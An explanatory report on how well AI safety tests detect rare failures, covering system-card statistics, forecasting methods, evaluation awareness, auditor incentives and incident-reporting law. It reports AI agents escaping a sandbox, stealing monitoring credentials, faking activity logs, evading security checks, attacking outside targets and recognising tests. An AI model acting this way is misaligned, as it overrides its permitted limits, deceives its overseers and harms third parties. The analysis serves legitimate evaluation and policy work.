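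Outside organisations also tested Astra. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gave it a simulated research task and counted the runs in which it falsified data labels. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 prompt injections, which are attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, set hard hacking exercises in a simulated environment and counted the runs in which Astra attacked targets outside the exercise.

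The last column of the table applies the rule of three (3 divided by the number of runs), assuming that the runs were independent and the scoring missed no failures.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Runs | Failures found | Lowest detectable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks, severity 3 or above | 54,218 | 34 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Coding tasks, severity 4 | 54,218 | 0 | 1 in 18,000 |
| Apollo, false labels | 10,000 | 17 | 1 in 3,300 |
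| Apollo, false labels, after the prompt explained the harm | 20,000 | 0 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Gray Swan, prompt injection | 1,810 attacks | 8.5% chance of a success within 15 attempts | 1 in 600 |
| AISI, exercise rules silent about the internet | 499 | 60 | 1 in 170 |
| AISI, exercise rules exclude the internet | 500 | 2 | 1 in 170 |

The coding test was large enough to compare the two models. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, 53% fewer than the 73 GPT-5.6 Sol received on the same tasks. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true difference could be roughly 30% to 70%, so the improvement on these tasks is probably real.

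The count of zero at severity 4 is weaker evidence. Even with a perfect monitor, it is compatible with a true rate of up to 55 per million tasks. OpenAI says the monitor has assigned severity 4 only as a false alarm or in synthetic tests, so it has no record of catching a real case. Each task also tests a single turn, which may contain many actions but follows a conversation that Astra did not produce. The evaluation could therefore miss a failure that develops over a long session.

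Apollo's 10,000 runs all used one simulated task. They give a precise failure rate for that task but very little information about other tasks, just as ten wordings of one question are not ten independent tests.

The text of the system card gives percentages for some tests without the number of runs. In one of these tests, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target, a honeypot, in the surrounding infrastructure. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of honeypot cases, which implies at least 400 cases. With 400 independent runs, finding no attacks would only rule out rates above about 1 in 130. The runs were probably not all independent, because OpenAI used only the hardest problems in the set. OpenAI warns that the absence of attacks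 does not show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

Another result suggests that a failure may still be possible when an evaluation records a rate of zero. In simulated workplaces, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0% of runs without instructions to ask for confirmation and in 0.3% of runs with them. The instructions are unlikely to have caused the disruptions. More likely, the true rate without them was also above zero, but there were too few runs to show it.

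A model with a high pass rate can still be likely to fail when an attacker makes many attempts. Astra resisted 99.79% of the prompt injections in OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attack has a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Anthropic's tests are of a similar size. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model's automated behavioural audit covers "thousands of simulated scenarios". If the scenarios were independent, 3,000 could detect a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and 9,000 could detect 1 in 3,000. But the audit looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, and each kind can probably appear in only some of the scenarios. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* records that, for that older model, Anthropic searched 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts for signs that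 the model was deliberately underperforming. That sample could detect a rate of about 1 in 330.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. How much this rules out depends on the number and quality of the testers' attempts.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make up for this difference by getting more information from each query.

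An ordinary test records whether the model's answer was harmful. But a language model produces its answers partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal in one test might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. If the harmful answer is a fixed piece of text, a tester can calculate this probability from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word, even if the model never produces the answer during testing.

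The next step is to rank the test queries by this probability. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

where C and c are positive constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest values in large samples. Under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. The formula then becomes a straight line if one plots −log(−log Q) against log n. They fit the line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extend it to larger numbers.

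Suppose, for example, that a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table.

| Number of queries | Chance of failure on the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The chance rose from 10^−6 to 10^−4, so the exponent shrank by a third. It shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failure, yet the forecast suggests that a million queries would include one that fails regularly.

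Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual result 72% of the time, but the misses were large enough that the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which extrapolates from all queries instead of the most dangerous ones, did worse and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the more harmful error for a company deciding whether to release a model.

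The researchers also ran a test closer to ordinary use. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a model into a sales or medical assistant, for example, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. Developers most need a forecast when no prompt in the test has raised that chance above half, and in those cases the average error was 14 points.

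The method's forecasts depend on which queries happened to be in the test, because they come from a line through ten points. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most a 1,000-fold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a million-fold increase. In one application, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew as they extended further beyond the test.

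The method also assumes that the test queries come from the same source as the real ones. But attackers change their queries when one fails, and users find new uses for a model. A failure with an unusual trigger may give no warning if no test query resembles the trigger.

Testing for rare failures can also be expensive. When a harmful answer can take many forms, the tester has to sample answers instead of calculating a probability. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. In 75% of cases, they then correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time. A large developer can afford a million short answers, but may not be able to afford a million runs of an agent that works for hours.

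### The same model under different conditions

A larger sample or a better forecast does not help if the test's conditions differ from those of real use, as they did for Volkswagen's diesels. In its technical report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI describes a new test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its assigned task. The rate can fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model runs with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software, or with the Codex set-up. OpenAI calls the Codex experiments preliminary, and its use of "can" suggests that the reductions are closer to a best case than an average.

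OpenAI ran the tests that led to the break-in without these protections, so the rates from such tests probably exaggerate the danger to customers from the finished product. But the model is the same, and its tendency returns when someone runs it without the product's instructions, as happens in internal research, where the break-in began.

Testing only the production version would also make the tendency much harder to find. If the failure rate falls from 50% to 0.5%, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure rises from 5 to about 600. A developer therefore has to test the bare model to learn what it tends to do, and the production version to estimate how often customers will encounter it.

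AISI found a similar effect when it changed the rules of its exercise. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in 0.4% when they excluded internet access more explicitly. This shows that Astra usually follows a clear rule, but the 12% figure may be closer to real work, where people leave many rules unstated.

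AISI's and OpenAI's tests also gave opposite results about which model is safer. Many of the attacks in AISI's simulation were attempted supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder plants malicious code in software that other people use. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In OpenAI's honeypot test, GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than Astra.

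Skill may explain part of the difference. In the simulation, Astra created fake identities and made legitimate contributions to a project to win its developers' trust. A weaker model might try the same thing and fail. Training may matter too. OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks, and the effect of that training may carry over better to the honeypot than to an open-source project. Whatever the cause, neither test is a good measure of how safe Astra is in general, as even the two AISI figures for Astra, 12% and 29.2%, are far apart.

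These simulations put no real project at risk, but a model may behave differently when it suspects it is in a simulation. AISI has also run tests with live internet access, which removes some of the artificiality but means that any harm is real. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. That is a failure rate of 8% per run, with a 95% range of about 4% to 15%. Counting all 19 actions as separate failures would overstate the evidence, because a run that has gone wrong once is likely to go wrong again.

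Task difficulty also matters. The break-in happened during a benchmark called ExploitGym, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. The unsolved tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared ways around the restrictions. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

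Benchmark designers normally try to remove impossible tasks as defects. Doing that here would have removed most of the situations that led to trouble. Agents in real use will sometimes get impossible tasks, for example because a file is missing or a login has expired. Anthropic says it has extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

### Models that recognise the test

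Elicitation is evaluators' effort to draw out the most a model can do. If they give the model too little time or poor tools, it will look weaker than it is. OpenAI therefore describes its capability results as a lower bound that better prompts, further training or longer runs might raise.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) found that this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Several developers and testers measured it again in 2026.

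The OpenAI and Apollo figures in the next table come from OpenAI's system card and count runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test. The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. They are based on readings of the model's internal state and count transcripts in which awareness of being tested seems to have influenced a choice.

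| Model | Setting | Share of runs or transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, "xhigh" effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, "xhigh" effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 2.8% |
| Several models | The original coding sessions | 0.76% |
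| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | 32% |

The two methods differ too much to compare results between companies. Within each method, newer models usually score higher. Counts based on written reasoning are also incomplete, since Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words.

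How much this weakens a test depends on which scenarios the model recognises as tests. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests at random, the test's sensitivity halves, and the evaluator only needs twice as many runs. But if the model recognises 99% of the scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave, sensitivity falls to 1%. Apollo's 20,000 clean runs would then rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 67, instead of rates above 1 in 6,700. Tempting scenarios may well be the easiest to recognise, because a convenient opportunity to misbehave looks like something a tester would set up.

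Evaluations can also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may act recklessly, expecting no consequences. In AISI's exercises, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and still attacked. If it attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, these results exaggerate the real danger. AISI does not yet know whether this is the case. It points out that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their task.

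OpenAI checked whether awareness of being tested could explain Astra's better results on the coding tasks. After it removed every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity 3. This makes awareness a less likely explanation, although the check would miss any awareness that a model left out of its written reasoning. OpenAI also asked another model to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. The judge wrongly chose the simulated session 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the simulation was fairly realistic, at least to that judge.

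cheema objects that Anthropic reports how common awareness is without estimating how much it changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That is the right complaint, because a rate of 43% could mean almost nothing or could undermine the whole audit. Evaluators could learn more by running the same scenario with and without clues that it is a test. Apollo was cautious about its own results. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, whether good or bad.

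Automated monitors, which score many of these tests, can also miss failures. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers told it to.

### How the scoring changes the result

The same test runs can produce very different results depending on how evaluators score them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, it published time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate.

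Neither choice is plainly wrong. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly. A model that finds an unauthorised way to the answer may also be more capable, and more dangerous, than one that gives up. A reader who sees only one of the two figures would not know that the choice of how to treat cheating changes the result by a factor of more than 20.

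Refusals cause a similar problem. OpenAI uses 60 multiple-choice questions to test whether its models know the practical details that someone would need to create a biological threat. Astra answered 63% correctly, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%, but it declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted those questions as correct, the score rose to 90%. The 63% reflects what Astra will tell someone who simply asks, and the 90% is an upper bound on what it knows. OpenAI used the higher score and treats Astra as highly capable in this area, which is the safer choice when deciding on safeguards.

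A score can also leave out the most important thing that happened in a run. ExploitGym measures whether a model can exploit a software flaw, and its score does not record a break-in at another company. Developers learn about such events only if they look at what the model did as well as whether it succeeded. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after incidents in its own hacking tests, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

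### How AI differs from cattle and cars

In some ways, AI models are much easier to test than cattle or cars. Testers can examine only one brain per dead cow, and a road test takes hours and can't be repeated exactly. A tester can run an AI model thousands of times from the same starting point, then change one sentence and run it again, as AISI did with the rules of its exercise. The tester can also log every action, so developers can later search old runs for a failure that nobody had thought of at the time. USDA could not have done this with cattle it had never sampled. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs and found that some of the behaviours behind it had become more common during training.

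Testing larger samples mainly takes more money and time. The harder problem is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. A cow's infection does not depend on whether a vet is watching. Volkswagen's cars did behave differently in the laboratory, but only because engineers wrote software to recognise the test. An AI model may learn to recognise tests as a side effect of training.

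A flaw that makes an AI model fail in one situation in a million is present in every copy of the model, unlike an infection in one cow in a million. Many copies can therefore fail together if that situation becomes common, and a monitor built on a closely related model may miss the failures because it has the same flaw. But discovering one failure can lead to a repair in every copy, so it is far more valuable than finding one infected cow.

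Test results for AI also go out of date quickly. USDA could combine seven years of samples because the cattle population changed slowly. Anthropic published system cards for different models on 1 and 22 September 2026, and tests of the older model are evidence about the newer one only to the extent that the two behave alike. Evaluators therefore have little time to collect a large sample for any one model. Apollo had three days to test Astra and gave this as one reason for its caution about the results.

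## Who has a reason not to look, and who controls the results?

AI developers run most of the tests of their own models and decide what to publish. How hard they look for failures depends partly on how much finding one would harm them. Economists have studied this problem in other industries since the 1980s, and an experiment in India measured what happens when the tested party no longer chooses or pays the tester.

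### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

The argument that a company can gain from ignorance has four premises:

- The company must disclose what it knows about the dangers of its product.
- Disclosing bad news costs it money, through lost sales, fines, lawsuits or delays.
- The company doesn't have to look for dangers, and ignorance costs it less than bad news does.
- Good news would not earn enough to make up for the risk of bad news.

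If all four hold, the company is better off not testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) write in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". A seller that is free to stay silent can't convince customers that it is silent because it hasn't tested. They assume the worst, so the seller may as well test and publish. When disclosure is mandatory, customers know that a seller with bad results would have had to reveal them, so they are less suspicious of an untested product.

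Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, reach a milder conclusion. In their model a test costs money, and if disclosure is voluntary, customers can't tell whether a silent firm has bad news or no news. For a firm that must disclose, the value of a test is

value = average profit over all possible results − profit if customers assume an average risk

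Suppose that half of all products are safe and half are dangerous, and that half of all firms test their products. A firm earns $64 million if customers know its product is safe, $16 million if they know it is dangerous, and $36 million if they assume an average risk. If disclosure is voluntary, customers suspect that some silent firms are hiding bad test results, and under the model's assumptions a silent firm earns about $28 million.

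| Profit in $ million | Firm must disclose | Firm may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and gets good news | 64 | 64 |
| Tests and gets bad news | 16 | 28 |
| Does not test | 36 | 28 |
| Average gain from testing | 4 | 18 |

The duty to disclose lowers the most a firm would pay for a test from $18 million to $4 million, because the firm can no longer hide bad news and no longer faces suspicion if it hasn't tested. Firms therefore test less, but they don't stop, because they still gain from testing. Polinsky and Shavell prove that this gain is always positive in their model.

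The fourth premise therefore fails in this version of the model, which leaves out penalties. If a bad test result also led to more than $8 million in fines, lawsuits or delays, and an untested product led to none, the firm in the example would do better not to test.

Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, so these findings don't prove that disclosure laws backfire. Under voluntary disclosure, firms find more dangers but keep them secret. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concluded that sellers should have to disclose, because being free to stay silent gives them too much reason to investigate. That result assumes that buyers and sellers start with the same information. In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) show that the result changes when sellers know more from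 the start, as AI developers surely do.

AI also differs from these models in who gets hurt. In the models, customers bear the harm, so good test results attract them. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed another company. If outsiders bear the harm, a good result is worth less to the developer, and the possible damage from a bad result matters more in deciding whether to test.

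### When ignorance stops paying

A similar problem arises when a company polices its own staff. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that monitoring prevents some offences but also exposes others, for which the company is then liable. Suppose a company expects ten offences a year, and the authorities discover two of them. Monitoring cuts the total to six but exposes 60% of them. The company now pays for 3.6 offences a year instead of two, even though its staff commit four fewer than before.

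One remedy, proposed in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997), is to set high penalties and reduce them for companies that monitor, investigate and report. In the example, the reduced penalty would have to be less than about 56% of the full one, and lower still to cover the cost of monitoring.

Under Arlen and Kraakman's proposal, even a company that did everything right would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. For an offence that does $1 million of harm and has a 50% chance of being detected, it would pay $2 million. Otherwise the company would not bear the true cost of its business and would do too much business. They thought American law at the time got the balance between leniency and liability wrong, both in the federal sentencing guidelines for companies and in the special protection that many states gave to environmental audits.

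Penalties for ignorance can also work. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careful or knew of the danger. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a disclosure requirement then makes no difference to the firm, because customers expect compensation. But strict liability works only if victims can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay, and neither is certain for a catastrophe caused by AI.

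The most direct solution is to make testing compulsory, but regulators rarely know enough to specify a good test. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle rules, which require manufacturers to test the brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must expose their product to a flame for 30 minutes but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. A company can comply with either rule without learning about the dangers it leaves out.

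*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, applies the same logic to AI. If a developer must report only what a risk assessment turns up, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the developer has a reason to do a superficial one or skip it. Arnold and Llerena also expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than those that don't. They suggest setting minimum requirements and letting companies submit anonymous, aggregated reports, so that companies aren't put at a disadvantage for looking thoroughly.

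### Auditors chosen by the factories they audit

A company that has to commission a test may still control the result by choosing the tester. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who is supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the air and water.

The scheme's rules included safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, and a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

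Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
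- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers re-checked a sample of plants in both groups.

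| Result near the end of the second year | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked particle readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Compliance does not explain this bunching. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but the re-checks found that 59% exceeded it.

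The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once. Using the same equipment, they reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement can't have come only from better auditors joining the scheme. Their readings were more accurate when their income didn't depend on pleasing the plant.

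About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, which Duflo and colleagues attribute to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit. When a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10% of cases, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

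The fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. It depends partly on a few plants with extreme readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the fall to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think these readings are genuine, because the plants had a record of violations.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. Random assignment alone might have done little if auditors could still take money from the plant without fear of a re-check. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the re-checkers might have started to collude with the auditors.

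The researchers put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

### Who sets and marks the tests for AI?

AI developers usually have more control over their tests than the factories in Gujarat had over their audits. A factory had to hire an outside auditor and send the report to the regulator. An AI developer doesn't have to invite outsiders, and if it does, it decides what access they get and for how long.

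The developer's control begins with the choice of tests. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure, in which the developer lists ways a model could cause harm, designs simpler tasks to stand in for them, and tries to get the model to perform those tasks. If the model fails, the developer infers that it is probably not dangerous. This inference holds only if the list of harms is complete, any model that could cause one of the harms could also do the simpler task, and the testers elicited the model's full capabilities.

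Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions. They are more optimistic where the risk is deliberate misuse by people, since experts may be able to foresee what a human attacker would try, but an AI system acting on its own might find a route to harm that no tester had considered. For future models, developers also assume that warning signs will appear well before the danger does, and no method exists to check this.

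One proposal is for regulators to make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend them to outside experts, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. Publication and outside review are hard to object to. The halt rule would probably stop all work on the most advanced models, since the proposal's own supporters say nobody can yet defend some of the assumptions. That may be the right policy, but the case for it has to address the size of the risk as well as the quality of the tests.

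Developers also decide what counts as a pass. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when sellers choose what information to provide, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. These certificates do not show how close a product came to failing. The same is true when an AI developer announces only that a model is below its danger threshold, and nothing prevents the developer from moving that threshold later. The paper concludes that a social planner could improve outcomes by raising the certification standard, but a developer that sets its own pass mark has little reason to raise it.

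The scoring rule can matter as much as the threshold. Whether Astra fell above or below OpenAI's threshold for biological threats depended on how refusals were counted. OpenAI made that decision itself and chose the cautious option.

Selective publication can mislead even if every published result is accurate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Some companies could test several variants privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 variants were equally good, chance alone would put the best score about two standard deviations above the average.

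Chatbot Arena measures popularity, not safety, but developers could report safety test results just as selectively. Suppose a developer runs five versions of a test, and a dangerous model has an independent 50% chance of passing each one. The model has about a 97% chance of passing at least one version. If the developer publishes only one passing result, readers can't know about the other four.

Developers have the most control over models they have not released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. California, New York and the EU's code of practice for AI developers expect companies to report on the risks of internal use, but each company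 writes its own report, in which it argues that the model is safe to use.

### Why developers want to keep control

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A detailed account of how a model broke into a server could help human attackers do the same, and the questions in a biological weapons test may be hazardous. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without being safer. A full description of a test can also reveal trade secrets about how a company trains its models.

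Critics of the present arrangements mostly accept that some information should stay confidential. Barnett and Thiergart would publish a developer's assumptions only if doing so would not alert attackers to new threats. Arnold and Llerena call for clear rules on confidentiality, and Maheshwari and colleagues would share most indicators of insider threats privately with regulators.

These are stronger reasons to withhold details from the public than from a regulator or an outside reviewer bound to secrecy, although each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. They also don't justify letting the developer choose the pass mark, since it can keep the questions secret while someone else decides what score is acceptable.

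Expertise is a better argument for the developer's role, but it only supports having developers help design the tests. Their staff know the model, have the computing power and can change a test within hours, while a government test might become as narrow as the one for bicycle brakes. The auditors in Gujarat also had the skills to measure pollution correctly, but they did so far more often once someone other than the plants they audited assigned them, paid them and checked their work.

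### Telling design from neglect

A weak test can come from a plan to hide failures, from carelessness, or from something in between. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests are psychologically unable to stay impartial. A developer's staff could likewise sincerely believe in a test that happens to suit the company. Three kinds of evidence can help distinguish these explanations.

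The strongest evidence of intent is a record of what people knew when they made a decision, and outsiders can rarely prove intent without one. Such records came out about Volkswagen's software and about the heart attacks missing from the VIGOR article on Vioxx.

The direction of errors can also help distinguish bias from carelessness. Careless auditors should sometimes overstate pollution and sometimes understate it, but the auditors in Gujarat erred mainly in the plants' favour. One could check an AI developer's evaluation in the same way by listing its judgement calls, such as how to count refusals or runs in which the model cheated. If ten independent calls were each equally likely to go either way, the chance that all ten would make the model look safer is about 1 in 1,000. Such a result would be good evidence of bias, though the bias might be unconscious.

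Timing can also help explain why a developer raised a danger threshold. A developer that raises the threshold before testing a model may have learned something about the risk. If it does so just after a model has crossed the threshold, the test result is a likely reason. Unfavourable results are also a likely reason when a developer repeats only the tests that produced them. USDA did the reverse with the Texas cow, when officials declined to follow up a reassuring result.

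No public evidence of intent to cheat on AI safety tests is nearly as strong as the Volkswagen software. Developers do have the motive and opportunity to hide failures, and the private variants tested on Chatbot Arena show that companies will publish results selectively when the rules allow it. But OpenAI has published several results that make its models look bad, and Anthropic has raised its own estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which is evidence that neither company is trying to hide every failure.

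But even when a developer publishes unflattering results, readers can't tell what it left out, because it chose which results to publish. To find out, an investigator would need a complete, dated log of the tests the developer ran, the thresholds in force at the time, and the results it had seen before changing a test or threshold. Developers probably already have most of these records, since computers run the tests.

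## Would AI incident reporting laws catch the serious failures?

AI developers hold most of the evidence about how their models fail. California makes them report certain incidents to the state, New York and Illinois will do the same from January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a good test case for all these laws because it is well documented, it harmed another company, and Mission Local reports that California's attorney general is investigating it.

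### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

| Kind of incident | Harm required | The July break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
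| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Far less harm |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None | Disputed |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the harm comes from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

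Three of the four kinds therefore require actual harm. If an AI agent escaped its developer and destroyed $900 million of another company's data without injuring anyone, none of the three would cover it. Two such attacks would not qualify either, because the law does not add incidents together.

The rule on stolen weights is the hardest to defend. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would have to report the theft only if someone died or was injured as a result. The harm would happen outside the developer's systems, as Gomez and colleagues point out, so the developer might never learn that the incident had become reportable.

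OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The intrusion was serious, but it caused far less harm than the first three kinds require, so only the fourth could apply.

### Deception, condition by condition

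The fourth kind needs no harm, but the model's behaviour has to meet four conditions at once:

- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer.
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.
- The manner in which it happens demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the first condition uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Evidence available by late August showed that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and outside investigators found that they had evaded automated security checks at both companies. It is hard to think of any model behaviour that would count as a deceptive technique if faking logs does not, although a lawyer could still argue that an agent pursuing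 a high score does not "intend" to deceive anyone.

The agents clearly got past OpenAI's controls. They escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, and read 956 secrets stored inside OpenAI, including the credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised an alert about them. But the statute requires a link between getting past the controls and the deception. An agent that escapes by exploiting a software flaw has subverted a control without necessarily deceiving anyone, so the faked logs and the evaded checks are the main grounds for a report.

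Under the third condition, the statute exempts only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. This makes the condition easier to meet than Mission Local suggests when it describes the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI's exercise was meant to measure hacking skill on set tasks, and Arnold and Llerena think the condition is arguably met.

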